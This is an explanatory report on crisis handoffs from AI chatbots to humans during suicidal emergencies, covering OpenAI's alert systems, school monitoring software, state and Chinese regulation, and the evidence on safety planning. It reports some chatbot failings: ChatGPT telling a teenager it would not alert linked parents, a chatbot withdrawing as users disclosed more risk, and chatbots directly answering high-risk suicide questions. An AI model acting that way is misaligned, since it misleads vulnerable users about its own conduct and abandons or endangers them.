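OpenAI's stated policy has been not to pass a crisis to a human being when an adult is at risk of suicide. In its August 2025 post on helping people in crisis, the company said it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, citing the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT conversations. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says OpenAI does notify the police when a conversation shows an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. For self-harm, the same post describes crisis resources, encouragement to seek help and alerts to parents.

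OpenAI announced an exception for minors in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*. It would first try to reach a suicidal teenager's parents, and would contact the authorities if it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent. When the parental alerts launched, the company was still working out how to contact the authorities. Its current help page for parents doesn't mention that step and tells them to call emergency services themselves, so it is unclear what happens if a teenager is in immediate danger and the parent is asleep.

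The police can also ask OpenAI for user data. OpenAI's policy on government requests (OpenAI, 2026) allows the company to release data without the usual legal process if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. If Joan's sister called the police but didn't know where Joan was, the police could ask OpenAI for help finding her. But someone would have to think of asking, and the request would add another wait.

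OpenAI also wrote in its 2025 post that it was exploring a more direct route, a network of licensed professionals whom people could reach through ChatGPT, ideally before a crisis became acute. This could provide a warm handoff if a professional were on duty. The Trusted Contact announcement, about eight months later, doesn't mention the network.

### Which services put a person in touch faster?

The fastest handoffs come from small services that already have staff. Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* (2026) tested two that American school districts provide to students. In Sonar, a trained person takes part in every conversation, with software suggesting replies. In Alongside, students talk to a chatbot, and school counselors can see its risk ratings on a dashboard. When the testers simulated crises in both, a person phoned the test account's guardian and notified the school within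 15 minutes of the first disclosure.

| Service | Who finds out | Human involvement | Type of handoff | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, adults | One trusted contact, if the user has named one | Staff review before an alert | The contact is asked to get in touch | Aim of under an hour for the review |
| ChatGPT, linked teenagers | The linked parent | Staff review before an alert | The parent is asked to check in | From under an hour to three days in tests, or no alert |
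| Claude | The user, through a banner | None before the banner appears | Cold | The software checks active conversations |
| Sonar and Alongside | The guardian and the school | Staff phone the guardian | Warm | Within 15 minutes in tests |
| Sona | A clinician | The clinician phones the user | Warm, if the user answers | Median of 7 minutes from alert to first attempt |

The ChatGPT alerts fall between a warm and a cold handoff, because nobody connects the user to a helper, but the user doesn't have to make the first call.

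It is harder to tell whether anyone at the company is reading a user's conversation with Google's Gemini or the companion apps. Liao and colleagues counted these chatbots' crisis referrals, but testers who see only the chat window can't observe what staff do.

Scale accounts for much of the difference in speed. Sonar serves about 25,000 young people and Alongside about 100,000, while OpenAI claims more than a billion weekly users for ChatGPT. A school also has a guardian's phone number on file for every student. OpenAI has one only if a family has linked its accounts, and it has no equivalent contact for most adults.

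Having staff doesn't help if the software gives them the wrong information. Alongside rated at least one disclosure of suicidal thoughts as "Risk Level: None", so a counselor looking at the dashboard could have missed it. Sonar's design avoids that problem, but coaches who approve suggested replies all day may stop reading them closely.

An app that specializes in mental health isn't necessarily safe. Common Sense Media rated Wysa, a mental health app with more than six million users, an unacceptable risk for teenagers and found that it didn't meet the standard set by the two school services. Two other apps in the review, Earkick and Youper, disappeared from app stores during testing, with no warning to users.

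### What happened when Facebook and schools tried this?

Companies were scanning messages for signs of suicide long before ChatGPT. In November 2017, Facebook expanded its software for detecting suicidal posts and live videos to most of the world, but not the European Union, where privacy law is stricter. Staff reviewed what the software found and could contact local emergency services. A year later, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people.

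That is roughly ten people a day, so a large platform can run such a system. We can't tell from this figure how many of them were about to attempt suicide, how many visits were unwelcome or how many people the software missed. Without those numbers, nobody can say whether the program prevented deaths.

More is known about school software, because public schools have to release some of their records. Gaggle, one of the best-known products, scans what students write in their school accounts and alerts staff to signs of self-harm, violence, bullying and other problems. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that Gaggle had flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months in Lawrence, Kansas. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 from homework.

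Being right a third of the time is good for rare-event detection. But Gaggle looks for many kinds of trouble, so the figure doesn't measure its accuracy for suicide risk. The Kansas alerts also show that such software can misclassify homework and fiction, and a general-purpose chatbot receives at least as much of both as a school account does.

In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary psychiatric examinations of students, according to the same report. Some of those students may have been in real danger, and the examination may have helped them, but others may mainly have learned to be careful about what they type.

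In a 2023 review of this kind of software, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, found little evidence on how accurate it is or whether it improves students' mental health. School staff did tell them about students at risk whom they would otherwise have missed. A school district could get better evidence by introducing the software in some of its schools a year before the others and comparing emergency visits for self-harm between the two groups.

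### Will people stop confiding in chatbots?

Many ChatGPT users were angry to learn that OpenAI scans conversations and may report some to the police. Futurism collected their reactions and noted that Sam Altman had recently argued that conversations with ChatGPT should have the kind of privacy people have with a therapist, lawyer or doctor. It also quoted a public defender who worried that lawyers who describe crimes to a chatbot could lose confidentiality. These objections mostly concerned reports about harm to others, but someone thinking about suicide could easily fear being reported too and keep quiet.

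Therapists may also break confidentiality to protect a patient in imminent danger. But a patient usually hears about this limit at the start and knows who will make the decision, while a ChatGPT user has never met the reviewers.

Trusted Contact addresses much of the objection. Users choose whether to join and whom to name, they get a warning before anyone reads the chat, and the contact never sees the chat. However, it protects only those who sign up.

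Parental alerts are harder to defend on these grounds, because a teenager may have agreed to the link under pressure. In some families, an alert could be dangerous. One of the invented teenagers in the 2026 test lives with an abusive father and is terrified that ChatGPT will contact him. A teenager can link to only one parent at a time and can't choose an aunt or a teacher instead, because the Trusted Contact feature is only for adults. In 2025, OpenAI said it was exploring a trusted emergency contact for teenagers, with parental oversight. That would give some teenagers a safer option, but an abusive parent might oversee the choice.

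Teenagers also need accurate information about who might find out. In one of Common Sense Media's test conversations, ChatGPT told a 16-year-old that it would not contact their parents, even though the accounts were linked and the alerts were on. A teenager who believed that and then faced a worried parent would have good reason not to trust the chatbot again.

Some evidence suggests that monitoring makes young people say less. In a 2021 survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, 58% of students agreed that they don't share their true thoughts online because they know they may be monitored. The question covered any kind of thought and any kind of school monitoring, so the result can't show how many suicidal teenagers would stop writing to a chatbot.

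How much that silence would matter depends on what companies do with the disclosures now. If a company passes nothing on to a human, a person who stops confiding in its chatbot loses no chance of human contact through the company. They would lose the chatbot's encouragement to call someone, which may be valuable, and they might tell a friend instead, or nobody. If confiding in a chatbot often hides distress from family and friends, as Laura Reiley believes it did in her daughter's case, losing some of these disclosures would do less harm than it seems to.

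OpenAI could measure the effect by offering Trusted Contact prominently to a randomly chosen group of users and comparing how often they and everyone else mention suicidal thoughts over the following months. A lower rate in the first group wouldn't prove that people were hiding their thoughts, since some might be feeling better or talking to the person they had named. A short, voluntary survey of both groups could help distinguish these explanations.

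## What does the law require, and does it set a deadline?

OpenAI built its alerts voluntarily and sets its own targets for them. Twelve US states have now passed laws on companion chatbots. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that all twelve require companies to detect suicidal messages and refer the user to crisis or mental health services. Software can do both without human involvement. Joan's chatbot gave her a crisis line number at 9:38, which may have been enough to comply, although no human knew about her yet.

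### What do New York and California require?

New York's law took effect first, on November 5, 2025. It covers "AI companions", systems that simulate a human relationship through sustained, personalized conversation. *Prohibitions and requirements* (New York State Senate, 2025) allows a company to offer one only if it has a protocol for making "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal ideation or self-harm and for referring the user to a service such as 988. The state attorney general enforces the law, and violations can cost up to $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*.

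Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* points out that the law doesn't define an "expression" of self-harm or say what steps beyond the referral are reasonable. Joan's remark that her family would be better off without her might not count as such an expression. If it doesn't, her chatbot's eight-minute delay in flagging the conversation would not violate the law.

California's SB 243 has been in force since January 1, 2026, and its crisis provisions apply to users of all ages. It bars a company from running a companion chatbot without a published protocol for preventing suicide-related content (LegiScan, *Companion chatbots*, 2025). The protocol must include a crisis referral if a user expresses suicidal thoughts, so the company needs some way to detect them. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

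SB 243 doesn't require human review or set a deadline for referring a user to crisis services. In Zane Shamblin's last conversation, ChatGPT reportedly took about four and a half hours to send a hotline number, and it is unclear from the law's wording whether such a delay would violate it.

It is also unclear which chatbots the law covers. California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of a later bill that uses the same definition, contrasts companion chatbots with general-purpose models like ChatGPT and Gemini. Two weeks later, California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) stated that ChatGPT and Gemini can be companion chatbots too. The second reading fits the text better, because SB 243 covers any system that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, and it exempts work tools only if people use them for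 nothing else.

From July 2027, companies must report to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made in the previous calendar year, and the office will publish data from the reports. The figures won't show how fast the companies acted, because a referral made after ten seconds counts the same as one made after four hours.

We don't yet know how much difference these laws have made. Liao and colleagues tested companion apps after both laws took effect, and the apps usually gave no crisis referral, even when the simulated user had a suicide plan. But the team worked mainly in Singapore, so the state laws may not have applied to its conversations.

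### Does Adam's Law require companies to alert parents?

California's second law, SB 1119, protects users under 18. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026, and its main requirements take effect on July 1, 2027. Lawmakers named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine. OpenAI, which his parents are suing, supported the law.

Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported that companies will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, a press release from the bill's authors, gives the same impression. But the final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), gives companies a choice. If a company determines that there is "a credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm by a child, it must do at least one of the following:

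- notify a parent "as soon as practicable", if the accounts are linked and the notice doesn't risk serious harm to the child
- give the child a quick way to connect directly to 988 or a similar crisis line

A company could therefore provide a call button without ever telling a parent about the danger. It must try to notify a parent only once it knows of a death or serious self-harm linked to the conversations.

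The button may well be faster, given how slowly some alerts reached parents in Common Sense Media's tests. But the teenager has to press it, and Joan had a number and didn't call. The law allows a company to use both the button and parent alerts, which would reach more people.

The words "as soon as practicable" also don't cover the whole wait, because the duty begins only when the company "determines" that a threat is credible and imminent. If a flagged conversation sits in a queue for five hours, the company could argue that it hadn't determined anything yet.

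Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm from a violation of the main safety rules can also sue, or a parent can sue on the child's behalf. Independent audits will begin by 2029 and will cover the company's crisis protocol. An auditor could compare the time of each alert with the time of the message that triggered it, but the law doesn't specifically require this. The public will see only a summary of the audit.

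### What do the other states require?

Hawaii's law is already in force, and laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum (2026) describes Oregon's definition of a companion chatbot as narrower than California's or Washington's, while five of the other states cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation, with some exceptions. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that Arizona's governor vetoed a similar bill.

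Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require companies' protocols to go beyond a first referral and include escalation procedures for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. This escalation doesn't necessarily involve a person. Oregon's law concerns how the AI itself provides "additional intervention" if someone keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after getting crisis resources. The company must base this intervention on clinical best practices.

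Oregon and Washington also require annual reports that include the number of referrals, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026). People can sue under both laws. IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that Oregon's law provides for statutory damages, a sum set by law regardless of the size of the person's loss.

Tobey and colleagues write that, apart from Oregon's, only Hawaii's law refers even indirectly to clinical practice, by requiring "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation. California's SB 243 has the same requirement, which they seem to have missed.

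Rules proposed by the Colorado Attorney General (2026) would define such a method and require scientific testing of its reliability, validity, sensitivity and specificity. The rules name several clinical screening tools as examples, including the ninth question of the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire. That question asks about thoughts of death or self-harm over the past two weeks, so a yes could mean that someone is in danger tonight or that they had such thoughts ten days ago. The rules were still open for comment in August 2026, and Seyfarth's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) gives January 1, 2027, as their planned start date.

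| Law | In force | Must the company detect danger? | Must a human become involved? | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, AI companions | November 5, 2025 | Yes, with reasonable efforts | No | None |
| California, SB 243 | January 1, 2026 | Yes, in effect | No | None |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | January 1, 2027 | Yes | Not necessarily | None mentioned by Tobey and colleagues |
| California, Adam's Law | July 1, 2027 | Yes, in effect | Only if the company chooses to notify a parent | "As soon as practicable" |

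### What about China and the US federal government?

In 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft for comment that went further than the laws in New York and California (*国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知*). According to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, the draft required companies to pass suicide and self-harm cases to human operators and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. That summary of the crisis rules includes no deadline.

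The agency and four other government departments issued the final rules on April 10, 2026 (Jiang, 2026, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*), and the rules took effect on July 15. The draft covered services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users. The final version, translated into Japanese in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), covers these services only if the emotional interaction is ongoing, so a general-purpose assistant that someone confides in once might fall outside it.

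Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) highlights safety assessments, measures against addiction, and extra protection for minors and elderly users in the final rules. The draft's human takeover provision shows what Chinese regulators considered, but companies there may not have to provide it now.

Comprehensive federal AI legislation in the United States was stalled in mid-2026, according to MultiState. Its *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that the Trump administration asked Congress not to override state laws that protect children from harmful chatbots. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into how seven companies test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children. Such an inquiry gathers information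 and doesn't set a deadline.

### Why did California drop its 12-hour deadline?

California came close to setting a deadline in hours. In April 2026, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119* (2026) described a version of Adam's Law that would have given companies 12 hours to notify a linked parent once a child's account showed a substantial risk of harm. The 12-hour deadline was still in the bill on July 1. By September, lawmakers had replaced it with "as soon as practicable" and added the option of a direct link to a crisis line.

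A twelve-hour limit would have been too slow for most acute crises. If severe suicidal intent lasts three hours on average, as Coppersmith's surveys of adults suggest, fewer than 2% of people would still be in the same severe spell after twelve hours. A parent might not hear until the next morning about a message their child wrote at 9:38 p.m. Under the new wording, a company that chooses to notify parents arguably has to do so within five minutes if it can.

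But a fixed limit is much easier to enforce. One of Common Sense Media's test alerts arrived three days after the first crisis-level disclosure, which would clearly exceed a 12-hour limit. Under the final law, a family who sued would have to show that the company could have acted sooner, relying mostly on records that the company holds.

Steve Padilla, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks, who wrote the bill, kept the 12-hour limit in it for months. Common Sense Media, Encode and Mothers Against Media Addiction supported the bill while it contained the limit, though the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doesn't quote them on the limit itself. Adam Raine's parents welcomed the final version as a "much needed step forward".

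The same analysis describes a December 2025 letter in which 42 attorneys general asked AI companies to publish timelines for responding to harmful chatbot output, such as 24 hours for high-risk cases. Those timelines were for fixing the chatbot, not for reaching the user. The attorneys general also asked companies to publish whether and when they would report conversations about self-harm to parents, the police or mental health professionals. They suggested no deadline for these reports, but outsiders could at least hold a company to the policy it published.

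### What are the objections to a deadline?

TechNet, a technology trade association, complained that SB 243 and Adam's Law would each require a crisis protocol, leaving companies unsure whether they needed two. Its letter mentioned a limit of 24 hours instead of 12. Lawmakers could have fixed the overlap by combining the protocols and keeping the deadline.

A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce raised a more serious problem, arguing that "severe" psychological harm to a "reasonable child" was nearly impossible to interpret. The 12-hour clock would have started when there was a substantial risk of any harm the bill covered, including this one, so a company might not have known when the clock had started. The final law's "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm is clearer, though companies could still disagree about what is imminent.

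The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, objected to the cost of the bill's audits and risk assessments. A short deadline for human review would also be expensive for small companies. To guarantee a response within 15 minutes, a company needs someone on duty all 168 hours of the week, which takes more than four full-time employees even if they receive only one alert. Adam's Law exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its audits until 2032. A similar exemption from a deadline would leave users of small apps without the deadline's protection, so a review service shared by small companies and staffed on call might be better.

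The industry objections in the committee's analysis don't include false alarms, but a deadline could cause more of them, because reviewers in a hurry might send parents more harmless cases. If a company could be fined for late alerts but not for missed ones, it could also avoid fines by flagging fewer conversations. To prevent this, regulators would also have to check samples of unflagged conversations.

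The analysis also doesn't discuss the privacy of a child whose parent receives an alert. A fast alert leaves less time to find out whether the child is safe at home. Adam's Law makes an exception if telling the parent could lead to serious harm, but a reviewer who sees only that night's messages may not know that the child mentioned a violent father a month earlier. The law requires companies to turn off a chatbot's memory of past conversations by default for children, but allows them to use information they need to keep a child safe.

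Deadlines are easiest to justify for steps that need no staff. A law could require a chatbot to give a crisis referral in its very next reply after an explicit statement of suicidal intent, which would cost little and share nothing about the user with anyone else. For human review, lawmakers could first require companies to publish their median review time and the time for their slowest tenth of cases, then use those figures to set a limit.

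## What can help within minutes, before another person arrives?

Joan's sister reaches her at 10:07, 29 minutes after the software flagged the conversation. If a chatbot persuades Joan to wait, her sister has time to reach her, but the delay would achieve little if most people who wait go on to die by suicide.

### Does gaining time save lives?

In *Where Are They Now?* (1978), Richard Seiden traced 515 people who had been stopped during a suicide attempt in a public place, some decades earlier. About 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes.

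All of these people were where somebody could see them, and those who hesitated were probably the easiest to stop. Many may also have received psychiatric care afterwards. So the 94% doesn't show what a delay achieves by itself, or for someone alone at home. But it is evidence against the belief that a person who survives one crisis will eventually die by suicide anyway.

Research on hospital patients supports Seiden's result. Carroll, Metcalfe and Gunnell (2014) reviewed 177 papers and estimated that 1.6% of people who come to a hospital after self-harm die by suicide within a year, and 3.9% within five years. Some of these patients had not intended to die, so the rates after a suicide attempt are probably higher. *Completed Suicide After a Suicide Attempt* reports that suicides among 100 patients in Helsinki continued to accumulate over 37 years.

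Studies of access to dangerous means avoid much of this selection problem because they count deaths in a whole area. Pirkis, Spittal and colleagues (2013) combined studies of barriers at places where people had repeatedly died by suicide, and found that deaths there fell by 86%. Similar deaths at nearby places rose by 44% because some people went elsewhere, but such deaths still fell by 28% across the cities.

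These figures can't rule out a switch to different means, so total suicides are a better test. Clarke and Mayhew (1988) showed that yearly suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, as a common means of suicide was disappearing from homes for unrelated reasons. Suicide was rising in most other European countries at the time. Some people may have switched to other means, but many clearly did not.

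Distance from dangerous items may also prevent the decision to attempt suicide. For *I didn't wake up in the morning*, Whiteside, Richards and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had attempted suicide within 60 days of reporting no suicidal thoughts on a health questionnaire. Eighteen said they had decided and acted in less than 15 minutes. Some described deciding when they noticed something dangerous within reach, and they might not have done so if it had been out of sight.

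Unlike a barrier, a chatbot depends on the person's cooperation, so the research on barriers doesn't show how many people in a crisis would move away from danger because software suggested it.

### What can people prepare in advance?

A safety plan is a short written guide to getting through a suicidal crisis, which a person usually makes with a clinician. *Automated Safety Plan Scoring in Outpatient Mental Health Settings* lists six steps:

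1. Recognize personal warning signs.
2. Try distracting activities that need nobody else.
3. Go to people or places that offer distraction.
4. Ask friends or relatives for help.
5. Contact professionals.
6. Make dangerous means harder to reach.

Stanley, Brown and colleagues (2018) compared patients at nine emergency departments for US veterans. At five, staff made safety plans with suicidal patients who didn't need a hospital stay, then followed up by phone. The other four provided their usual care. Over six months, 3.0% of the 1,186 patients with plans showed suicidal behavior, compared with 5.3% of the 454 who received usual care. That is one fewer person showing suicidal behavior for about every 44 who made a plan.

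The researchers did not assign patients at random, so other differences between the hospitals may explain part of the result. The phone calls may have helped as much as the plan did.

Crisis response planning is a similar method that takes a single session. The person typically writes their warning signs, coping strategies, reasons for living and sources of help on a card. In a 2017 trial, Craig Bryan and his colleagues randomly assigned 97 US soldiers either to make such a plan or to promise not to harm themselves. Within six months, three of the 65 soldiers with a plan attempted suicide, compared with five of the 32 others.

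After accounting for people who dropped out, the researchers estimated a 76% reduction in attempts. Ohio State University's *Assessment of Emotion Regulation Strategies Used When Suicidal*, a registry entry for a new study of 334 adults, repeats that figure. But that estimate is based on only eight attempts. With one more attempt among the soldiers with plans and one fewer among the others, the reduction would have been only about 50%.

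Both teams gave people the plan before any later crisis and tracked outcomes over months, so their results don't show how well a plan works in the ten minutes after someone decides to act. Many crises are also too short for making a plan, because a safety planning session usually takes 20 to 45 minutes, according to Barrigón, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) in *Impact of Digital Safety Plan Activation on Subsequent Emergency Departments Visits*. Joan would have needed to make hers during the weeks when she had only passing thoughts.

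Well over a third of suicidal patients with a safety plan never use it, according to *Just in Time Interventions for Reducing Short Term Suicide Risk*, which describes a trial now under way.

Barrigón and colleagues helped 78 emergency patients in Madrid set up the plan in a phone app and told them to open it in any later crisis. Over the following year, 31 did so, and the researchers estimated that these patients were 50% less likely to return to the emergency department for suicidal thoughts or behavior. But people who open a plan may already be more willing to look after themselves. The published margin of error, a reduction of between 27% and 66%, also seems too narrow, since only 24 people returned. A rough calculation from that number doesn't rule out that the app made no difference.

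### Does help sent to a phone work during a crisis?

Phones can also prompt people to practice coping skills in daily life. In *Acceptability and Feasibility of an Ecological Momentary Intervention for Managing Emotional Distress*, Kleiman, Bentley and colleagues (2024) taught suicidal hospital patients skills from cognitive behavioral therapy, which works on unhelpful thoughts and habits. After the patients went home, an app offered them exercises three times a day for four weeks. The prompts came at random times, so only some reached people at a bad moment. Participants responded to about half of the prompts, and their negative emotions tended to fall right after an exercise.

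That fall may have happened even without the exercises. The app asked about feelings before and after each exercise, but only once in surveys without an exercise, so it didn't measure how much people improved on their own.

Strong suicidal thoughts also seem to make the exercises harder. Ball, Flics and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of engagement with in-the-moment digital CBT during periods of distress*, rated 945 exercises by 23 of these patients for how complete and relevant their answers were. Most were good, but the quality fell when suicidal urges or intent were stronger. When patients did better work on one skill, replacing an unhelpful urge with a safer action, their suicidal intent fell more. That link could be due to chance, because the researchers tested three skills against 11 thoughts and feelings. They found three significant links among the 33 they tested, when one or two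 would be expected by luck.

A larger trial tested a therapy app rather than help timed to a crisis. It randomly assigned 266 psychiatric inpatients to this app or a control app, according to HealthDay's *Suicide Specific Therapy App Effectively Cuts Suicidal Behavior in High Risk Inpatients* (2025). Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2025), whose scientists worked on the trial, reported 58.3% fewer repeat attempts among people who had attempted suicide before. But the app did not significantly change the time to a first attempt in the group as a whole, according to STRENGTHENS's *Digital therapeutic for inpatients with elevated suicide risk*. The result for people with earlier attempts is promising but needs its own trial.

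Evidence on tools that offer help at the right moment is scarce, according to *The Application of AI to Ecological Momentary Assessment Data in Suicide Research*, a 2025 review. It mentions ten studies that tested such tools, with generally good results.

Better evidence may come from the trial that described how many patients never use their plans, which is now testing ways to get them to do so. The trial is micro-randomized, meaning that researchers repeatedly assign help at random so they can compare what happens after different kinds of help in the same person. *Just-in-time Interventions*, another registry entry for the trial, lists 185 participants and includes a phone call from a clinician as an option only at high-risk moments. The trial is due to finish on December 31, 2026.

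SmartCrisis 2.0, a randomized trial in Madrid, sends phone surveys to two groups but gives help to only one. *Association Between Suicidal Ideation and Negative Affect* describes that help as a safety plan, supportive messages and brief exercises. Because both groups answer the surveys, comparing them can separate the effect of the help from the effect of frequent questions about suicide.

### What could a chatbot do in its next reply?

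By 9:38, Joan has said that she means to act, so her chatbot should ask whether she is safe right now. It no longer needs to ask whether she is thinking of suicide. The right time for that question was 9:30, after her remark about her family.

Dazzi and colleagues (2014) reviewed 13 papers and found no significant increase in suicidal thoughts after researchers asked about them, despite the common worry that asking will put the idea in someone's head. But some of the 16 participants Spangenberg and colleagues interviewed said that frequent phone surveys had occasionally triggered or intensified their suicidal thoughts. The researchers found no sign that the surveys had triggered suicidal actions.

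A person's denial of suicidal thoughts may also be falsely reassuring. Whiteside and colleagues cite a study of 132 psychiatric patients who died by suicide within 30 days of an evaluation. At first, 67% had denied having suicidal thoughts.

The chatbot next has to help Joan through the following few minutes. Whiteside and colleagues propose three steps for someone with overwhelming suicidal urges: postpone major decisions for 24 to 48 hours, cool down with cold water, and find another person, make eye contact and ask them for distraction. A chatbot could suggest these steps, and the third would bring in human help sooner, but nobody has yet shown that they prevent attempts. Since Ball's patients did worse on written exercises when their suicidal intent was high, suggesting one short step at a time is probably better than giving a long list.

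Sentio's *An AI Chatbot Withdrew as Users Disclosed More Suicide Risk* reports that one chatbot instead withdrew as fictional clients disclosed more risk. The evaluation involved 43 therapists and trainees and used statements about seven risk factors, such as hopelessness and an earlier suicide attempt. The statements were in random order, which makes it less likely that one particular sequence explains the result.

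*Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm* (Kelly, Franz and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 29 papers and found that no chatbot had recommended limiting access to dangerous means without being prompted. The chatbots were generally warm and supportive but often took several turns to refer people to human help. The review covers research up to December 2025, so newer models may do better.

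The chatbot could ask Joan, without naming particular dangers, to move away from anything she might use to hurt herself or to go to a neighbor. If someone else is at home, they can help. In a pilot study, Czyz, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2025) texted parents after a young person's emergency visit to help them keep their child safe. The parents found the texts acceptable, but a full trial still has to test whether they reduce risk.

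A chatbot must also avoid giving information that makes an attempt easier. Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, sent 30 questions about suicide to five AI models, 100 times each. The consumer apps directly answered 4.6% of the questions that clinicians considered very high-risk. The rate was 24.8% through the interface that other companies use to build apps on the models. A small app built this way may therefore lack protections that people expect from the well-known chatbot, unless its developer adds them.

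If Joan had made a safety plan and shared it with the chatbot, its next reply could include the plan's most useful step, so she wouldn't have to remember or find it. The order of the steps matters. In the Madrid app, people least often opened the sections on creating a safe environment and reasons to live, which came last in the menu. A chatbot could put the step about creating a safe environment first.

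Finally, the chatbot could help her call someone. The most relevant trial is from 2019, before today's chatbots. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock ran it with Koko, a mental health app (*Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment*). Users entered the study when software flagged their posts as a sign of a current crisis (*Brief Online Help-seeking Barrier Reduction Intervention*). Some then got a short automated message meant to correct misconceptions that discourage people from using crisis services. Their use of these services was 23% higher than in the comparison group.

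Unlike the trials of safety planning, this one tested help during a crisis. If 20 out of 100 people would otherwise contact a crisis service, a 23% increase would raise that to about 25, a useful gain for an automated message that takes almost no time to send. But the researchers relied on people's own reports, fewer than half of the participants answered the follow-up, and the result does not show whether the message prevents suicide attempts. A button that starts the call, like the direct link that Adam's Law allows for children, might help more.

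### Have chatbots shown that they can do this?

No published trial appears to show that a chatbot prevents suicide attempts by supporting people during a crisis. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites one review in which only 16% of mental health interventions based on language models had been rigorously tested for effectiveness. In another review it cites, only 18% of the studies that involved clients had a protocol for detecting acute risk such as self-harm.

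Some teams have started with preparation, which is safer to test. ReachMD's *Chat-based Crisis Response Planning Shows Promise for Preventing Teen Suicide* (2026) describes a pilot in which brief, structured chat sessions helped adolescents choose coping strategies and people to contact. The researchers worked in emergency departments and outpatient clinics and mainly studied whether the method was practical and whether the teenagers completed their plans. If the method also prevents suicide attempts, it could help people who decline or miss an appointment with a clinician.

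Expert ratings cover the crisis itself, but they measure the quality of a reply rather than what happens to the person. Scienceline (2026) reported on a study of 29 chatbots, 24 of them intended for mental health care. The researchers rated how each chatbot intervened when a user seemed suicidal, for example by suggesting a hotline, as adequate, marginal or inadequate. They found that the mental health chatbots fell short. A chatbot could do well on such a test by promptly giving a hotline number, even if the person, like Joan, never called it.

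### Could a chatbot that keeps talking delay human help?

A chatbot that only gives a hotline number and refuses to say more may leave someone with nobody to talk to. Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* that companies choose this approach partly to avoid legal liability. The researchers want chatbots to act as gatekeepers, a role also raised in the Partnership on AI consultations, and to keep supporting the person during the referral, for example by letting them practice a call to a crisis line.

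The paper presents an argument rather than a trial. Several of its authors work or have worked for Microsoft, which makes a chatbot, and two work for a company that sells suicide prevention training. Its warning that a cold referral can backfire relies on a study of internet searches. In that study, people who used online mental health screening tools that referred them to in-person care were more likely to search later for ways to end their lives, but those tools may have attracted people who were already at higher risk.

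The opposite danger is that a warm, patient chatbot becomes a substitute for a person. Joan might feel understood enough to put off calling her sister, but still be in danger when she closes the app. Kaveladze and colleagues acknowledge the risk of emotional over-reliance. They want chatbots to say that human support is more reliable and to recommend emergency care when needed, even if the user objects.

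The crisis will usually outlast half an hour of good conversation. If severe suicidal intent lasts 1.2 to three hours on average, only 15% to 33% of people would come out of it without help in the 29 minutes between 9:38 and 10:07. So the chatbot has to keep Joan company while it gets her to a person.

Alerting someone while continuing the conversation avoids much of the conflict. If a chatbot spends 20 minutes trying to calm Joan before it alerts anyone, it delays the response by 20 minutes. If it sends the alert at 9:38 and keeps writing, the conversation doesn't delay the alert, though it could still make Joan less willing to pick up the phone. Crisis Now reports that Therabot, a mental health chatbot, lets users in a high-risk chat keep talking while it attempts crisis intervention, as one of several safeguards.

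The choice is harder for chatbots that can't alert anyone, but a randomized trial could help settle whether they should continue the conversation after giving a crisis number. When users mention suicidal thoughts, the chatbot could give half of them a crisis number and end there. It could give the other half the same number in the first line, offer to start the call and continue the conversation. Researchers would then need to find out how many people in each group spoke to another person within the hour, and how many attempted suicide.

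## How fast would the whole chain have to be?

Joan's chain took 37 minutes, 29 of them after she wrote that she had decided to act. The wait and the review took 14 of those 29 minutes, and her sister took the other 15 to notice the message and get through. The interviews with survivors show roughly how many people would still have had time left after five minutes, 29 minutes, or an hour.

### How many attempts could an alert come before?

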